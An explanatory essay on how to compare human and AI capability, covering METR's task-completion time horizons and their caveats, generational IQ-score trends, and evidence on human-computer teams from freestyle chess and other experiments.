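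A one-hour horizon refers to tasks that take people an hour, and AI systems usually finish several times faster. A system with that horizon doesn't have an even chance of success on every one-hour task. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* gives the example of GPT-5, which then had a horizon of 2 hours 17 minutes. On tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, GPT-5 always succeeded at about a third, always failed at another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

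The figure also applies only to this kind of work. METR found horizons 40 to 100 times shorter for tasks that require a system to operate a computer by looking at its screen.

### The people behind the unit

The human data come from more than 800 timed attempts, which took 2,529 hours in all. The people who attempted the longer tasks were professionals with an average of about five years' relevant experience. Of the 169 tasks, 148 had human timings, and researchers estimated the length of the other 21.

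Apart from the very short tasks, people succeeded in only 286 of 558 attempts, and Kwa and colleagues ignore the failed attempts when they calculate the length of a task. They argue that many people failed for reasons that don't apply to machines, such as boredom or a gap in their expertise. The pay scheme also gave people a reason to guess or give up early, because they could move on to a task on which they expected to earn more.

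Leaving out people's failed attempts makes tasks look shorter. Suppose two people finish a task after 2 and 4.5 hours, and a third gives up after 8. The task's length, taken as the geometric mean of the successful times, is 3 hours. If the third person would have needed at least 8 hours, the length is about 4.2 hours or more. Including that person would add more than an hour to the time horizon of a system that completes such tasks half the time. The bias is probably largest for long tasks, which people often completed less than half the time, so METR may be underestimating the best systems and how fast they improve.

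The choice of people has the opposite effect, because they were new to each problem and experienced insiders can be much faster. When METR gave contractors several real issues from its own software, the contractors took 5 to 18 times as long as the staff who maintained it. One issue took a maintainer 5 minutes and a contractor 81. AI systems' results fitted the contractors' times better than the maintainers' times.

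If the same ratio applied to all of METR's tasks, a horizon of 110 minutes would equal 6 to 22 minutes of a maintainer's time. The true reduction is probably smaller, because METR designed its main tasks to need little background knowledge, and the ratio comes from a handful of issues. Still, METR's reference group is closer to skilled freelancers on their first day than to experienced employees.

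### Growth until the tasks ran out

In the 2025 study, GPT-2 (2019) had a horizon of 2 seconds and o3 (April 2025) had one of 110 minutes. The horizons of the best systems had doubled about every seven months. Steady doubling limits how much errors in the human working times affect a forecast, as it does for errors in the estimates of the brain's computing power. If every task really took people twice as long as METR thought, a forecast would move by only seven months.

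In January 2026, METR (2026) enlarged the set to 228 tasks. The doubling time since 2019 was still about seven months, but the doubling time since 2024 was 89 days, compared with 109 days on the old tasks. The new tasks raised GPT-5's estimated horizon by 55% and lowered those of two versions of GPT-4 by 35% and 57%, so part of the apparent acceleration depends on which tasks METR uses.

In early March, METR corrected a mistake that had made all the fitted curves slightly too shallow. The strongest systems succeed at most of the tasks, so their success rate drops to 50% only near the longest tasks in the set, and a shallower curve gives them a longer time horizon. The correction shortened recent horizons by up to 20%. METR (2026) estimated a horizon of 11 hours 59 minutes for Claude Opus 4.6, then the leading model.

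That figure is still sensitive to which tasks are included and how they are scored. When METR counted all of the model's failures on tasks under 15 minutes as successes, the model's horizon fell to 9 hours. This happened because better results on easy tasks make the curve steeper, so it reaches 50% at a shorter task length. Without the publicly available tasks, the horizon was 7 hours 11 minutes.

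METR's *February 2026 progress report* (2026) described the enlarged task set as nearly saturated. In May, METR added an early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview to its graph and warned that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with its current tasks. None of the tasks takes longer than 30 hours, and as of January METR had timed people on only 5 of the 31 that take eight hours or more.

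The lengths of the other 26 are estimates. METR calculates that about one estimate in five is wrong by more than a factor of four. The longest estimates are especially likely to be too high, and correcting for this might reduce Opus 4.6's horizon by 25% to 40%, though METR is very unsure of the size. Suitable tasks were already scarce in 2025, when the leading systems' horizons fell between one and four hours. *How to game the METR plot* points out that this range contained only 14 tasks. If METR's graph levels off above 16 hours, the most likely reason is a lack of suitable tasks.

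### Success rates at each length

Kwa and colleagues extended their trend to a one-month horizon, or 167 working hours, and got a date between mid-2028 and mid-2031. No horizon, whether a working day or a month, corresponds to human level, because people also fail long tasks. When Kwa and colleagues applied the same calculation to the people they had timed, the human horizon was about 1.5 hours.

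By that standard, o3 had already passed people in April 2025. Kwa and colleagues think the figure is artificially low because the pay scheme encouraged people to give up. They would have expected about eight hours, the longest they paid anyone to spend on a task.

*Is METR Underestimating LLM Time Horizons?*, a forum post from early 2026, proposes comparing the success rates of people and machines at each task length. The curves cross at the length where the two rates are equal. The table gives approximate rates for METR's testers (a horizon of 98 minutes and a steepness of 0.38) and for GPT-5 as METR first measured it (137 minutes and about 0.58).

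| Length of task | People | GPT-5 |
|---|---|---|
| 15 minutes | 74% | 86% |
| 1 hour | 57% | 67% |
| 4.5 hours | 36% | 36% |
| 16 hours | 22% | 16% |

GPT-5 is ahead of humans on tasks of up to about 4.5 hours and behind on longer ones. The curve for Claude Opus 4.5, released a few months later, is nearly as shallow as the human one. The two curves don't meet until a task length of 444 billion minutes (more than 800,000 years), so in practice the model is ahead at every length.

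The result depends heavily on how well people do on long tasks. If they could complete 50% of 16-hour tasks instead of 22%, Opus 4.5 would be ahead only on tasks of up to 36 minutes. The 50% is hypothetical, and the 22% is read off the fitted curve at 16 hours, far beyond the eight hours for which METR paid people. Comparing success rates makes more sense than choosing a time horizon and calling it the human one, but the human data are too weak to support either result.

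The post also projects that AI systems will be ahead of people on tasks of every length by September 2026 using the measured human curve, or by April 2027 using a much stronger one, on which people complete 80% of 16-hour tasks. The dates are close together because the projection assumes that the crossing length grows at an accelerating rate and becomes infinite within a finite time. That assumption rests on few models, and the post acknowledges that the statistical evidence depends on which models are included.

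Kwa and colleagues make a related argument about their own measure. An AI system that could do everything human experts can do, with a success rate of at least 50% on tasks of any length, would have no finite 50% horizon. A horizon that doubles at a steady rate always stays finite, so growth would have to speed up before such a system arrived. METR notes that there is little data on how much it might speed up. In a model by the forecasting group AI Futures, changing only the assumption about this speed-up can move the arrival of an automated programmer from 2028 to 2050.

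Yet a machine can surpass people without meeting that condition. If people complete 22% of 16-hour tasks and a machine completes 30%, the machine is ahead, but its 50% horizon is still below 16 hours. A machine is better than people at every length if its success curve always stays above theirs, even if its success rate falls below 50% at some length. A graph of 50% horizons could therefore keep rising at a steady pace through the date when machines overtook people at every length.

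### Crossings along a budget

Success rates don't measure how much time or money each side spends. *RE-Bench* (Wijk et al., 2024) compared human experts with AI agents, which are AI systems that can run programs and act on the results, on seven research problems in machine learning. One problem was to make a training program run faster without changing what it does. With two hours per problem, the best agents scored four times as high as the experts. With eight hours, the experts scored slightly higher than the best agents, and with 32 hours, spread over several attempts, they scored twice as high as the best agent.

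The curves therefore crossed somewhere between two and eight hours of work, rather than on a particular date. People may start slowly because they first have to familiarize themselves with a problem. METR's researchers reviewed recordings of 50 attempts at their own tasks and found that people spent over a quarter of their time reminding themselves of relevant information.

METR (2026) reports the same pattern in PaperBench, a 2025 benchmark: agents lead on small budgets and people lead on large ones. But on RE-Bench, the experts' lead at eight hours did not last. METR counts an attempt as a success if the agent reaches the average score of people who worked for seven to nine hours. Claude 3.5 Sonnet, from 2024, succeeded in 11% of attempts and o3 in 40%. By early 2026, Opus 4.6 succeeded in 86% to 100% of attempts on each of the four problems that its predecessor had not fully mastered.

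In little more than a year, the crossing had moved past eight hours of human work, at least against the average expert. This comparison differs slightly from the original because METR doesn't hold agents and people to equal budgets. The problems are also public, though Anthropic told METR that it had not trained its models on them. These later results don't show whether agents or people would now do better with 32 hours each.

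Comparing agents and people given equal time can be misleading because an hour of an agent's work may cost much less than an hour of a person's. In the 2025 study, more than 80% of successful attempts cost under a tenth of what a human expert would have charged for the same task. METR therefore proposed in 2026 to put money on the horizontal axis, counting wages, the cost of running the AI system and the computing time for experiments. An agent's *expenditure horizon* is the budget at which it achieves the same improvement as people would with the same money.

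METR tried this on the NanoGPT speedrun, a public contest to train a small language model as quickly as possible. Interviews with two frequent contributors suggested that a 1% improvement takes about 16 hours of work, or roughly $2,500. The agents started from a record of 85.56 seconds. GPT-5 and Opus 4.1 made no real progress, but GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.8 did. After METR spent more than $10,000, the expenditure horizons ranged from $0 to about $3,000.

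For $3,000, people would be expected to improve the record by 1.2%, or about one second. The best agents were therefore cheaper for roughly the first second of improvement, and people were cheaper after that. The human estimate is rough because it depends on two people's recollections and an assumed wage of $150 an hour.

Even if an agent beats people on a $1,000 budget, running it twice does not double the gain. METR's explanation is that agents can find only certain kinds of improvement. Once they have found those, spending more money helps little, while people can still find others. If agents' returns no longer shrank faster than people's, the curves would not cross, and agents could be ahead at every budget.

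### When the unit shrinks

Human working time is a convenient unit only while people work at the same speed. If an AI tool let workers finish eight-hour tasks in four hours, and METR timed its tasks again with workers using that tool, a system's eight-hour horizon would drop to four hours, although the system had not changed. If tools halved the time needed for every task every 14 months, a horizon that doubles every seven months when measured at workers' original speed would double only every 14 months when measured at their current speed.

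METR's timings include people working with and without AI tools. For most tasks longer than a minute, METR excluded attempts in which people used forbidden AI tools. The RE-Bench experts were allowed to use AI tools, and Kwa and colleagues acknowledge that this may have raised the scores that agents have to match.

AI tools save people the most time on tasks that AI does well, so researchers can't correct for the time saved with a single factor. For example, two tasks might each take people eight hours without AI, but with it, the one that is easy for AI might take 30 minutes and the one that is hard for AI seven hours. New timings of people using AI would count the first task as short and the second as long.

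In the extreme case, people hand the whole task to an AI system and only write the request and check the result. Any task that the system could do reliably and people could check quickly would then take them minutes. As the system improved, the tasks it could do would appear shorter, and its measured horizon might never become long, however capable it was.

METR can avoid this by keeping the old timings, much as economists use the prices of a fixed year to compare incomes over time. The unit would then be an hour of work by a contractor in the early to mid-2020s, mostly without AI. But METR also needs longer tasks, which require new timings. People who now use AI every day may work more slowly without it than contractors did a few years earlier. If so, the new tasks would look longer than if those earlier contractors had been timed on them, and AI systems that complete them would seem to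 have longer horizons.

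## Intelligence-test scores across generations

Intelligence tests cover much broader groups than chess and Go records, which describe people who are exceptionally good at one game. Researchers can trace average test scores back to 1909. The averages rose so much during the twentieth century that drawing human scores as a flat line would be misleading for most of that period, but in several rich countries they have since levelled off or fallen. Psychologists disagree about whether either trend means that people's abilities changed.

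The rise is called the *Flynn effect*, after James Flynn, who documented it systematically in the 1980s.

### How researchers detect a rise

An IQ score shows where a person stands relative to others of about the same age. The publisher gives a new test to a large sample and sets the sample's average at 100 and its standard deviation, a measure of spread, at 15. If *x* is a person's raw score, *m* the sample's average and *s* its standard deviation, the person's IQ is

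100 + 15 × (*x* − *m*) / *s*.

The *norms* are the values of *m* and *s* that the publisher obtained from that sample. Each new version of the test has its own norms, so the average IQ stays at 100.

*To g or Not to g?* (Giangrande, Womack and colleagues, 2026) describes two ways to compare scores across generations. Researchers can give the same people an old and a new version of a test. If they average 106 on the old version and 100 on the new one, the sample used to set the new norms performed about 6 points better than the one used for the old norms. Researchers can also give the same test to successive generations and compare the raw scores. Both methods have weaknesses. A new version may contain different kinds of questions, and a study that runs for decades may recruit different kinds of people over time.

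Giangrande and colleagues analyzed in two ways the scores of 1,187 twins from the Louisville area in Kentucky, who took three versions of a children's IQ test between 1957 and 1999. Both analyses showed a rise, but gains were larger on nonverbal tasks, such as copying patterns with blocks, when the researchers compared test versions, and slightly larger on verbal tasks when they compared children born in different years.

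### A century of gains

Psychologists often distinguish *fluid intelligence*, the ability to solve unfamiliar problems without relying on previous knowledge, from *crystallised intelligence*, the use of knowledge gained through experience and education. Completing a pattern of shapes mainly tests fluid intelligence, while a vocabulary test mainly tests crystallised intelligence. A *full-scale* IQ score combines results from several kinds of task.

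*One Century of Global IQ Gains* (Pietschnig and Voracek, 2015) combined 271 samples from 31 countries, almost 4 million people in all. *Measurement-Invariant Fluid Anti-Flynn Effects in Population—Representative German Student Samples (2012–2022)* (Oberleiter, Patzl and colleagues, 2024) summarises its results as gains between 1909 and 2013 of about 30 points for full-scale IQ, 35 for fluid intelligence and 25 for crystallised intelligence. Full-scale scores therefore rose by roughly 3 points a decade, though the pace varied and had slowed by the end of the period.

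Genetic change over a few generations is far too small to explain gains of this size. The usual explanations are better nutrition, medical care and schooling.

### The line at 100

If scores rose by 3 points a decade, a group of people with an average IQ of 100 on 1932 norms would average 80.5 on 1997 norms. With a standard deviation of 15, about 24% of them would score below 70, a common threshold for intellectual disability, compared with about 2% on 1932 norms. About one in 2,000 would score above 130, also compared with about 2% on 1932 norms. The psychologist Ulric Neisser, quoted in Wikipedia's *Flynn effect*, describes much the same result for an earlier generation, of whom "nearly one-quarter would have appeared to be 'deficient'".

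A 20-point gap between generations probably doesn't mean the same thing as a 20-point gap between two people today. If it did, a quarter of people in the 1930s would have been intellectually disabled in practice, which is hard to believe.

Resetting the norms also affects any graph that gives AI systems an IQ and represents people by a line at 100. That line is flat because each new set of norms defines the average as 100. Suppose people average 30 correct answers on a test, with a standard deviation of 10, and a machine gets 40. Its IQ is 115. If the next generation averages 34 with the same spread, the machine's IQ drops to 109 on the new norms. The graph would show the machine getting worse and people staying the same, even though the machine still gets 40 and people have improved.

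Old norms make whoever takes the test look better. In *Wait, Where's the Flynn Effect on the WAIS-5?*, Winter, Trudel and Kaufman (2024) explain that American guidelines for diagnosing intellectual disability recommend subtracting 0.3 points for every year since the publisher collected the norms. The correction can determine whether a prisoner may be executed, because the US Supreme Court banned the execution of people with intellectual disabilities in 2002. By the same rule, a machine with an IQ of 105 on thirty-year-old norms, which is above average for the previous generation, would score 96 against people today, which is below average.

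Human gains of 0.3 points a year would barely delay a quickly improving machine from catching up with people. The larger problem is that test norms reflect how hard the questions are for people, so a single score, as with the estimated ability scales, can mislead when questions that are hard for people are easy for machines, or the reverse.

### Falling scores and rising ones

In Norway, average scores began to fall with men born after 1975. Bratsberg and Rogeberg (2019), in *Norwegian IQ scores are falling*, report that both the earlier rise and the decline also appear among brothers with the same parents. This rules out explanations that depend on which families have more children, and makes immigration an unlikely cause. Something in the environment must have changed, but Rogeberg told Science Norway that they don't know what.

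Danish conscripts' scores rose from the 1950s to the 1980s and later stagnated and fell, according to *Cognitive Testing Practices for Basic Military Training in the Nordic Countries*, a 2026 review. Finnish scores rose until 1997 and then declined. Flynn and Shayer (2017), in *IQ decline and Piaget*, put the average Nordic loss after 1995 at 6.85 points per thirty years, or about 2.3 per decade. *The secular trend of intelligence test scores*, a study of Danish men born between 1940 and 2000, cites an analysis that found falling scores in 13 countries in Africa, Europe and the Americas.

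The rise in Americans' scores seems to have slowed without clearly reversing. Winter and colleagues looked at 186 people who had taken both the 2008 and the 2024 versions of the leading IQ test for adults. The difference between their scores implied a gain of 1.2 points a decade instead of the usual 3. Flynn and Shayer, however, found that US scores kept rising at their old pace until 2014. Both findings could be right if nearly all the gain since 2008 came before 2014. But a second comparison, of 98 sixteen-year-olds, also implied a gain of 1.2 points a decade since about 2013, so the rise may not have stopped completely.

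The largest recent fall in the table below comes from Germany, where Oberleiter and colleagues compared the scores of 19,474 school pupils, mostly aged 15, tested in 2012, 2018 and 2022. The pupils worked out which shapes continued a sequence. This is a typical test of fluid intelligence, the kind of ability that rose fastest in the twentieth century.

| People tested | Period | Change in IQ points per decade |
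|---|---|---|
| Nordic countries | After 1995 | −2.3 |
| German pupils, reasoning with shapes | 2012–2022 | −4.7 to −5.2 |
| Americans aged 16 to 90 | About 2008–2023 | +1.2 |
| Europeans aged 50 and over, five separate tasks | 2005–2022 | +0.9 to +4.0 |

The figures for older Europeans come from *Executive function Flynn effects are independent of psychometric g in aging populations* (Andrzejewski, Fries and Pietschnig, 2026). The study used the first interviews of 128,610 people in 22 countries, so practice at the tests could not inflate later scores. Scores rose most for naming as many animals as possible in a minute and least for simple percentages and fractions. The gains shrank considerably once the researchers allowed for age and education, according to *Europe's older adults are getting smarter each generation*, a summary by SHARE-ERIC, the organisation that runs the survey.

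The later participants were about a year younger on average, and the part of the gain due to that age difference doesn't show whether people of a given age improved. But they were also better educated, and if education raised their scores, that improvement belongs in the graph's human line.

*Domain-specific patterns of the Flynn effect*, a newer conference abstract, describes a meta-analysis of more than 3,000 changes in test scores between 1909 and 2025, based on over 2 million people. The results suggest that a single trend for IQ hides important differences. Trends ranged from a loss of 0.11 points a year to a gain of 0.30, depending on the ability tested, and also varied between countries. Over 30 years, those rates would add up to a loss of about 3 points or a gain of 9. The researchers also warn that many of the scores may not be comparable over time, so even these separate trends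 are hard to interpret.

### When the same question gets harder

Scores from different generations are comparable only if the test has measurement invariance, meaning that people of equal ability have the same chance of answering a given question correctly, whenever they were born.

Suppose a vocabulary test has 20 words and 70% of young adults in 1960 know each one, so the average score is 14. By 2000, five of the words have gone out of fashion, and only 30% of young adults know each of those. The average falls to 12, a loss of 7.5 IQ points if the standard deviation is 4. But the young adults of 2000 may know as many words in total, including new ones that the test leaves out.

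To look for such problems, researchers compare people from different generations who seem equally able on the test as a whole, and check whether some questions have become unusually easy or hard for one generation. *Increasing IQ Test Scores and Decreasing g* (Andrzejewski, Oberleiter and colleagues, 2024) describes a case where this can overturn a result. A 2015 report found that French adults' scores fell between 1999 and 2009, but other researchers reanalysed the data and found no evidence of a decline in ability, because particular questions had worked differently in the two groups.

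Higher scores in a later generation may not reflect greater ability alone. *Confirming the Cognition of Rising Scores* found that a test in which people continue a series was not invariant between two generations tested at the same age, meaning that it did not measure ability in the same way in both. The paper argues that researchers can now predict which questions will show the largest gains, even within one type of test. Such predictable differences would be odd if people had simply become better at every kind of reasoning.

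The German test passed the invariance check, and Oberleiter and colleagues conclude that the pupils' ability really fell. But the pupils of 2012 worked on paper and the later ones on computers. If using a screen made all 16 questions slightly harder, or slowed pupils down on a test with a 14-minute limit, the result would look like a fall in ability. The check can't detect a change that affects all the questions equally, because it only reveals questions that have changed relative to the others. German pupils have also done worse on computer versions of school tests in mathematics and reading than on paper versions.

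Most of the fall coincided with the switch to computers. Scores fell by roughly 4 to 5 IQ points between 2012 and 2018, but by only about 1 point between 2018 and 2022, when both groups used computers. The later loss equals about 2 to 3.5 points a decade, and that period included the pandemic school closures. The German data are therefore good evidence of a small recent decline, but weak evidence that ability fell by 5 points in ten years.

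### General ability or separate skills

People who do well on one kind of mental test tend to do well on others. Psychologists summarise this pattern with a statistical factor called *g*, or general mental ability. If people had become more intelligent in general, scores should have risen most on the tests most closely related to *g*. Giangrande and colleagues found that this was not strictly true. Some psychologists therefore call the gains "hollow". Others reply that uneven gains are to be expected, because better living conditions may encourage people to specialise.

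Norwegian conscription records are unusually good evidence of how scores change across generations because the armed forces have used the same test of shape patterns, word similarities and mathematics since 1954. *Reevaluating the Flynn effect, and the reversal* (Nordmo, Norrøne and Lang-Ree, 2025) found that total scores rose until 1993, mainly because young men did better on the shape patterns, and then fell because they did worse on word similarities and mathematics. When Nordmo and colleagues separated general ability from skill at each type of question, they attributed neither the rise nor the fall to general ability.

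The review of Nordic military testing mentions two likely reasons for the decline: people now rely on digital tools for calculations, and some of the test's vocabulary is out of date. RiotIQ, which sells IQ tests, reports in its summary of the study, *Reevaluating the Flynn effect, and the reversal*, that mathematics scores have fallen below their 1957 level, while scores on the pattern questions have held steady since the peak.

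In the blog post *The Demise of the Flynn Effect*, Cremieux concludes from the Norwegian results that intelligence has hardly changed. That conclusion is too strong, because if a test no longer measures general ability in the same way, its scores can't show whether that ability rose or stayed the same. Three types of question are also a narrow basis for estimating general ability.

Researchers in Austria have a different explanation for the mixed trends. *Inconsistent Flynn effect patterns* (2024) reports that scores rose on all the mental tests but the correlations between the tests weakened by up to 7%, which could mean that people are specialising. The smaller study by Andrzejewski and colleagues, of 1,392 Austrians, also found gains on every test between 2005 and 2018. A single general factor explained 90.8% of the variation in scores in 2005 and 89.2% in 2018, a difference that could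 easily be due to chance.

*Generational IQ test score changes and the positive manifold of intelligence* (Oberleiter, Wurzer and colleagues, 2025) compares specialisation to a decathlete who trains for only one event. The athlete's total score rises at first because he gains more in that event than he loses in the others. As the gains shrink, the losses outweigh them and the total falls, although he is better than ever at his chosen event. This could explain why IQ scores rose and then declined. But the study found no weakening of the correlations between test scores among 204 Austrian military pilots and air traffic controllers, a small and highly selected group. Correlations can also weaken because low scorers catch up and the differences between people shrink, so the case for specialisation remains tentative.

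How much this dispute matters for a comparison with machines depends on what the vertical axis measures. If it shows scores on the Norwegian pattern test, the human line should rise until about 1993, because young men answered more of those questions correctly, whatever the reason. If it shows "general intelligence", the data don't establish whether the line should rise, fall or stay flat.

### Average scores and the best performers

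An average can rise without any improvement at the top. In a population with an average IQ of 100 and a standard deviation of 15, about one person in 740 scores above 145. If everyone gains 5 points, the share above 145 nearly triples. But if low scorers gain most, so that the average rises to 105 while the standard deviation shrinks to 13.3, the share above 145 doesn't change.

The evidence on who gained is mixed. In Denmark, low scorers improved most. Among American teenagers, Winter and colleagues cite a study in which scores rose by 3.5 points a decade for those with IQs above 130 and fell by 4.9 for those below 70. Flynn and Shayer report that the number of high scorers in Britain dropped sharply on three tests based on the psychologist Jean Piaget's stages of reasoning. Average scores therefore don't show how the best performers changed, and the samples used to set IQ norms include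 too few top scorers to measure them well. The norms for the latest American adult test come from 2,020 people, about three of whom would be expected to score above 145. Chess and Go records are much more informative about elite performance, though only in those games.

Test scores are an even poorer measure of what people know collectively, because everyone takes the test alone. Suppose two people each score 60 on both medicine and engineering. A generation later, one scores 90 on medicine and 20 on engineering, and the other the reverse. Their average has dropped from 60 to 55, but together they can now score 90 on both subjects. If people have become more specialised, average scores could be falling while collective knowledge grows.

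IQ tests also exclude most of the tools people use outside the exam room. Norwegian conscripts may be worse than their grandfathers at arithmetic by hand but still get more sums right at work, because they have calculators.

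## People working with computers as the human side

One objection to drawing human capability as a flat line is that the line should show what people achieve with their computers. Most people now work with calculators, search engines or AI systems within reach, so a line for unaided people describes an unusual situation. A line for people with computers would rise as machines improve, and it might seem that machines could never cross it.

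### From Licklider's interim to Nishio's graph

In *Man-Computer Symbiosis* (1960), the psychologist J. C. R. Licklider argued for a partnership between people and computers, though he thought it would be temporary. He conceded that machines alone would do the best thinking in the distant future, but expected a "fairly long interim" in which people and computers would make the main intellectual advances together. A group that studied the US Air Force's research needs had predicted that machines would not solve many military problems on their own before 1980. Licklider estimated that this left about five years to develop the partnership and 15 to use it, but added that the 15 "may be 10 or 500".

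In *Augmenting Human Intellect*, Engelbart (1962) treated a person and their tools, concepts and methods as one system. He wanted that system to understand complex problems faster or better and to solve them. On this view, a test that forbids tools measures only part of the system.

Nishio graphed the idea for his 2017 lecture in Tokyo, with a line for "human + computer" that rises as computers become more capable. Some of his audience concluded that computers would never surpass people. In *Machine Intelligence and Human Intelligence*, he replied that he had objected only to leaving the computers people use out of the comparison.

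Nishio also doubted that every advance in computing greatly raises the combined capability of people and computers. A new tool helps most when it speeds up the slow part of the work. Image recognition had improved dramatically by 2017, but scientists still made progress by reading papers, running experiments and writing up the results. He thought sharing papers online had done more for science than deep learning had.

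### A team that can't lose by definition

People who use a machine can never do worse than the machine alone if they copy its answer whenever it is better than their own. This is true by definition, and it would stay true if they copied every answer and contributed nothing, in which case the graph would show the same curve for both sides. Measuring how much the person adds to what the machine achieves alone is more informative.

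*What Counts as Strategic Reasoning* (2026), a review of chess research, distinguishes two measures of how well people and machines work together. *Augmentation* is the person's gain from the machine, calculated as the team's score minus the person's score alone. *Synergy* is the team's score minus the score of its better member alone. If a person scores 60, a machine 80 and the team 75, augmentation is 15 points and synergy is −5.

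A person working with a machine can do worse than the machine alone because people often can't tell whose answer is better. Suppose a person answers 60 of 100 questions correctly, first alongside a machine that gets 80 right and later alongside one that gets 95 right.

| | Earlier machine | Later machine |
|---|---|---|
| Both are right | 52 | 58 |
| Only the machine is right | 28 | 37 |
| Only the person is right | 8 | 2 |
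| Neither is right | 12 | 3 |
| Team's score with perfect judgement | 88 | 97 |
| Team's score if the person always copies the machine | 80 | 95 |
| Team's score if the person picks the right answer 85% of the time | 83 | 91 |

The last row refers to the questions that only the person or only the machine answers correctly. The person has to pick the right answer on more than 78% of these questions for the team to beat the earlier machine, and on more than 95% to beat the later one. A person who picks correctly on 85% of them therefore adds three points to the earlier machine's score but takes four points off the later one's. This happens because the later machine makes so few mistakes that overruling it is usually an error.

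### Amateurs with three computers

Chess has the longest record of teams of people and computers. In *freestyle chess*, players may use any help during the game, including several engines and other people. Players call a team of people and engines a *centaur*.

The first PAL/CSS Freestyle Tournament took place online in 2005. When four players remained, *Scintillating chess in the PAL-CSS Freestyle tournament* (ChessBase, 2005) tentatively concluded that the strongest chess player on the planet was "a GM armed with a computer". Four days later, *Dark horse ZackS wins Freestyle Chess Tournament* (ChessBase, 2005) reported that two amateurs from New Hampshire had won.

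Steven Cramton was rated 1685 and Zackary Stephen 1398. They used three ordinary computers and four commercial chess engines. In the final they beat the grandmaster Vladimir Dobrov 2½–1½, although he also had computers and a colleague rated above 2600. Without computers, a player rated 1685 could expect to score about half a point in 100 games against someone rated 2600. Some people suspected Garry Kasparov of secretly helping the amateurs, which he denied.

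A final of four games is weak evidence, but the pair had also come through a qualifying stage and finished ahead of the powerful chess computer Hydra. They presumably won because they were better at getting good moves out of engines, for example by deciding which positions to analyse for longer, since their own chess knowledge can't explain the result. The skill people need in a team may therefore be quite different from the skill the machine has taken over.

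### How the advantage in chess shrank

There were eight PAL/CSS tournaments between 2005 and 2008. Centaurs did better than engines overall, but not every time. *Mission Control takes over in Freestyle Tournament* (ChessBase, 2007) reports that a 32-processor machine playing alone came first among 112 participants in the stage before one of the finals.

Ken Regan's *Freestyle Chess Versus Computers Alone* compares the moves in 850 freestyle performances with those in almost as many performances by engines alone from the same years. He analysed both with Stockfish 4, a stronger engine from 2013. Freestyle teams had 85 of the 100 performances that most often matched Stockfish's choice of move. When he ranked performances by the average size of their errors, however, the teams did slightly worse than the engines.

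Even in the best years for human-computer chess teams, their advantage depended on the measure used. But the engines with the lowest average error had two hours for their first 40 moves, more than freestyle players usually had, so average error may underrate the teams.

By 2013 the advantage seemed to be disappearing. Business Insider's *Humans Are On The Verge Of Losing One Of Their Last Big Advantages Over Computers* reported economist Tyler Cowen's view that a person with a computer had generally been better than a computer alone in 2008, but that this was less and less often true.

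The most detailed evidence comes from the following year. *The Freestyle Battle 2014* (Nickel, 2014) reports on a tournament with 30 participants. Before each round, they could choose to play as a centaur or let an engine play alone. After 18 of the 29 rounds, centaurs had won 24 games against engines, drawn 59 and lost 13. They scored 55.7% of the points, which corresponds to a lead of about 40 Elo points.

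This lead is less secure than it looks:

- With only 96 games, the margin of error is about 6 percentage points, so the two sides may have been equally strong.
- Centaurs had White, who moves first, in 54 of the 96 games. They scored 65% with White and 44% with Black. With equal numbers of each, their lead would have been about 31 Elo points.
- Against a private engine called Cryptic, which ran on very powerful computers, centaurs won 4 games, lost 4 and drew 22. Their whole lead came from games against other engines.

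According to Nickel, the tournament's director, people could still help by choosing promising openings, comparing engines that disagreed, giving critical positions more time and exploiting known weaknesses in an opponent's engine. But they also made operating mistakes and took longer to move, while an engine playing alone could use all of its opponent's thinking time to prepare a reply.

In one game, a centaur trusted several engines that rated a position as a draw, and missed a winning queen move. When Nickel tested the position afterwards, Stockfish took three minutes to find the move, and Houdini, another leading engine, took 80 minutes to rate it as even slightly advantageous. A person who sensed that the position needed longer analysis could have won the game. Such opportunities became rarer as engines became faster.

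In a similar tournament in 2017, an engine playing alone came first and the best centaur came third. One tournament doesn't prove that people had become useless, and Kasparov still believed that year that a good operator with an engine could beat the strongest computer. But later tournament results show little sign of a human advantage. The advantage probably disappeared between 2014 and 2017.

Engines overtook unaided people in 1997 or 2006, so counting engines as part of the human side delayed the crossing in chess by 8 to 20 years. Chess seems a fair test of Nishio's graph in one field. The line for people with engines rose along with the line for engines alone and stayed above it for some years, but people's contribution shrank until the two lines were indistinguishable.

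Draws make it hard to date more precisely when people stopped improving on the computer's play in chess. In 2014, centaurs (teams of people and computers) drew 72.5% of their games against each other. If both sides play well enough to avoid losing, a person who finds slightly better moves still only draws. Tournament results can show that people no longer affect the score, but not that they never improve a move.

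### Choosing between engines without a person

Even after chess engines became much stronger than people, a person might still have known when to trust one engine over another. Marginal Revolution's *“Centaur chess” is now run by computers* (2024) reports that for years the best engines were so strong that choosing between them made no sense. Engines built on different principles later made the choice worthwhile again, but a program now makes it.

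A simulation supports the idea that a weaker chess player can still help a stronger one. *Modeling the Centaur* (Shoresh, 2024) paired Maia, a program that imitates human moves, with the much stronger engine Leela, and a third component chose whose move to play. Shoresh found a high potential for synergy in principle, meaning that Maia's move was sometimes better for the team. Shoresh also trained a neural network to recognise those moments, and it outperformed a chess expert at this.

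That is evidence that a stronger player can learn something from a weaker one. It is little comfort to people, though, because programs filled all three roles. If a network can both imitate the human player and determine when to follow it, the advantage counts as computer capability.

### Experiments outside chess

In the comments on a LessWrong post by avturchin, one reader doubted that the lesson of chess applies to all human work, since chess has few options and no hidden information. The writer gwern replied that Cowen and Kasparov had been happy to generalise from chess while the results favoured people.

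Results on other tasks are mixed. *When Combinations of Humans and AI Are Useful* (Vaccaro et al., 2024) combined data from 106 experiments that tested people alone, AI alone and both together. On average, the combinations did better than people alone (positive augmentation) but worse than the better of people alone and AI alone (negative synergy).

The combinations tended to gain when people were better than the AI, and to lose when the AI was better. This fits the example of the 100 questions, in which the same judgement helps with a weak machine and hurts with a strong one. The combinations also did relatively better when people were creating something than when they were choosing between given options. In creative work, a person can use part of a machine's draft and rewrite the rest, whereas someone choosing between two diagnoses can't combine parts of each.

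The average is a poor guide to what skilled teams could achieve. The experiments date from before mid-2023, and many participants had little practice with the system, whereas Cramton and Stephen's 2005 win depended on their experience with engines. But most people who get a new AI tool are more like the participants, so negative synergy may be common in practice.

Access to a capable AI system doesn't guarantee that people will do better with it than without it. In a randomised trial published in 2026, 153 novices attempted a series of tasks in a biology laboratory. Some could use AI systems as well as the internet, and the others could use only the internet. Of those with AI, 5.2% completed the core sequence of tasks, compared with 6.6% of those without it, a difference that was not statistically significant.

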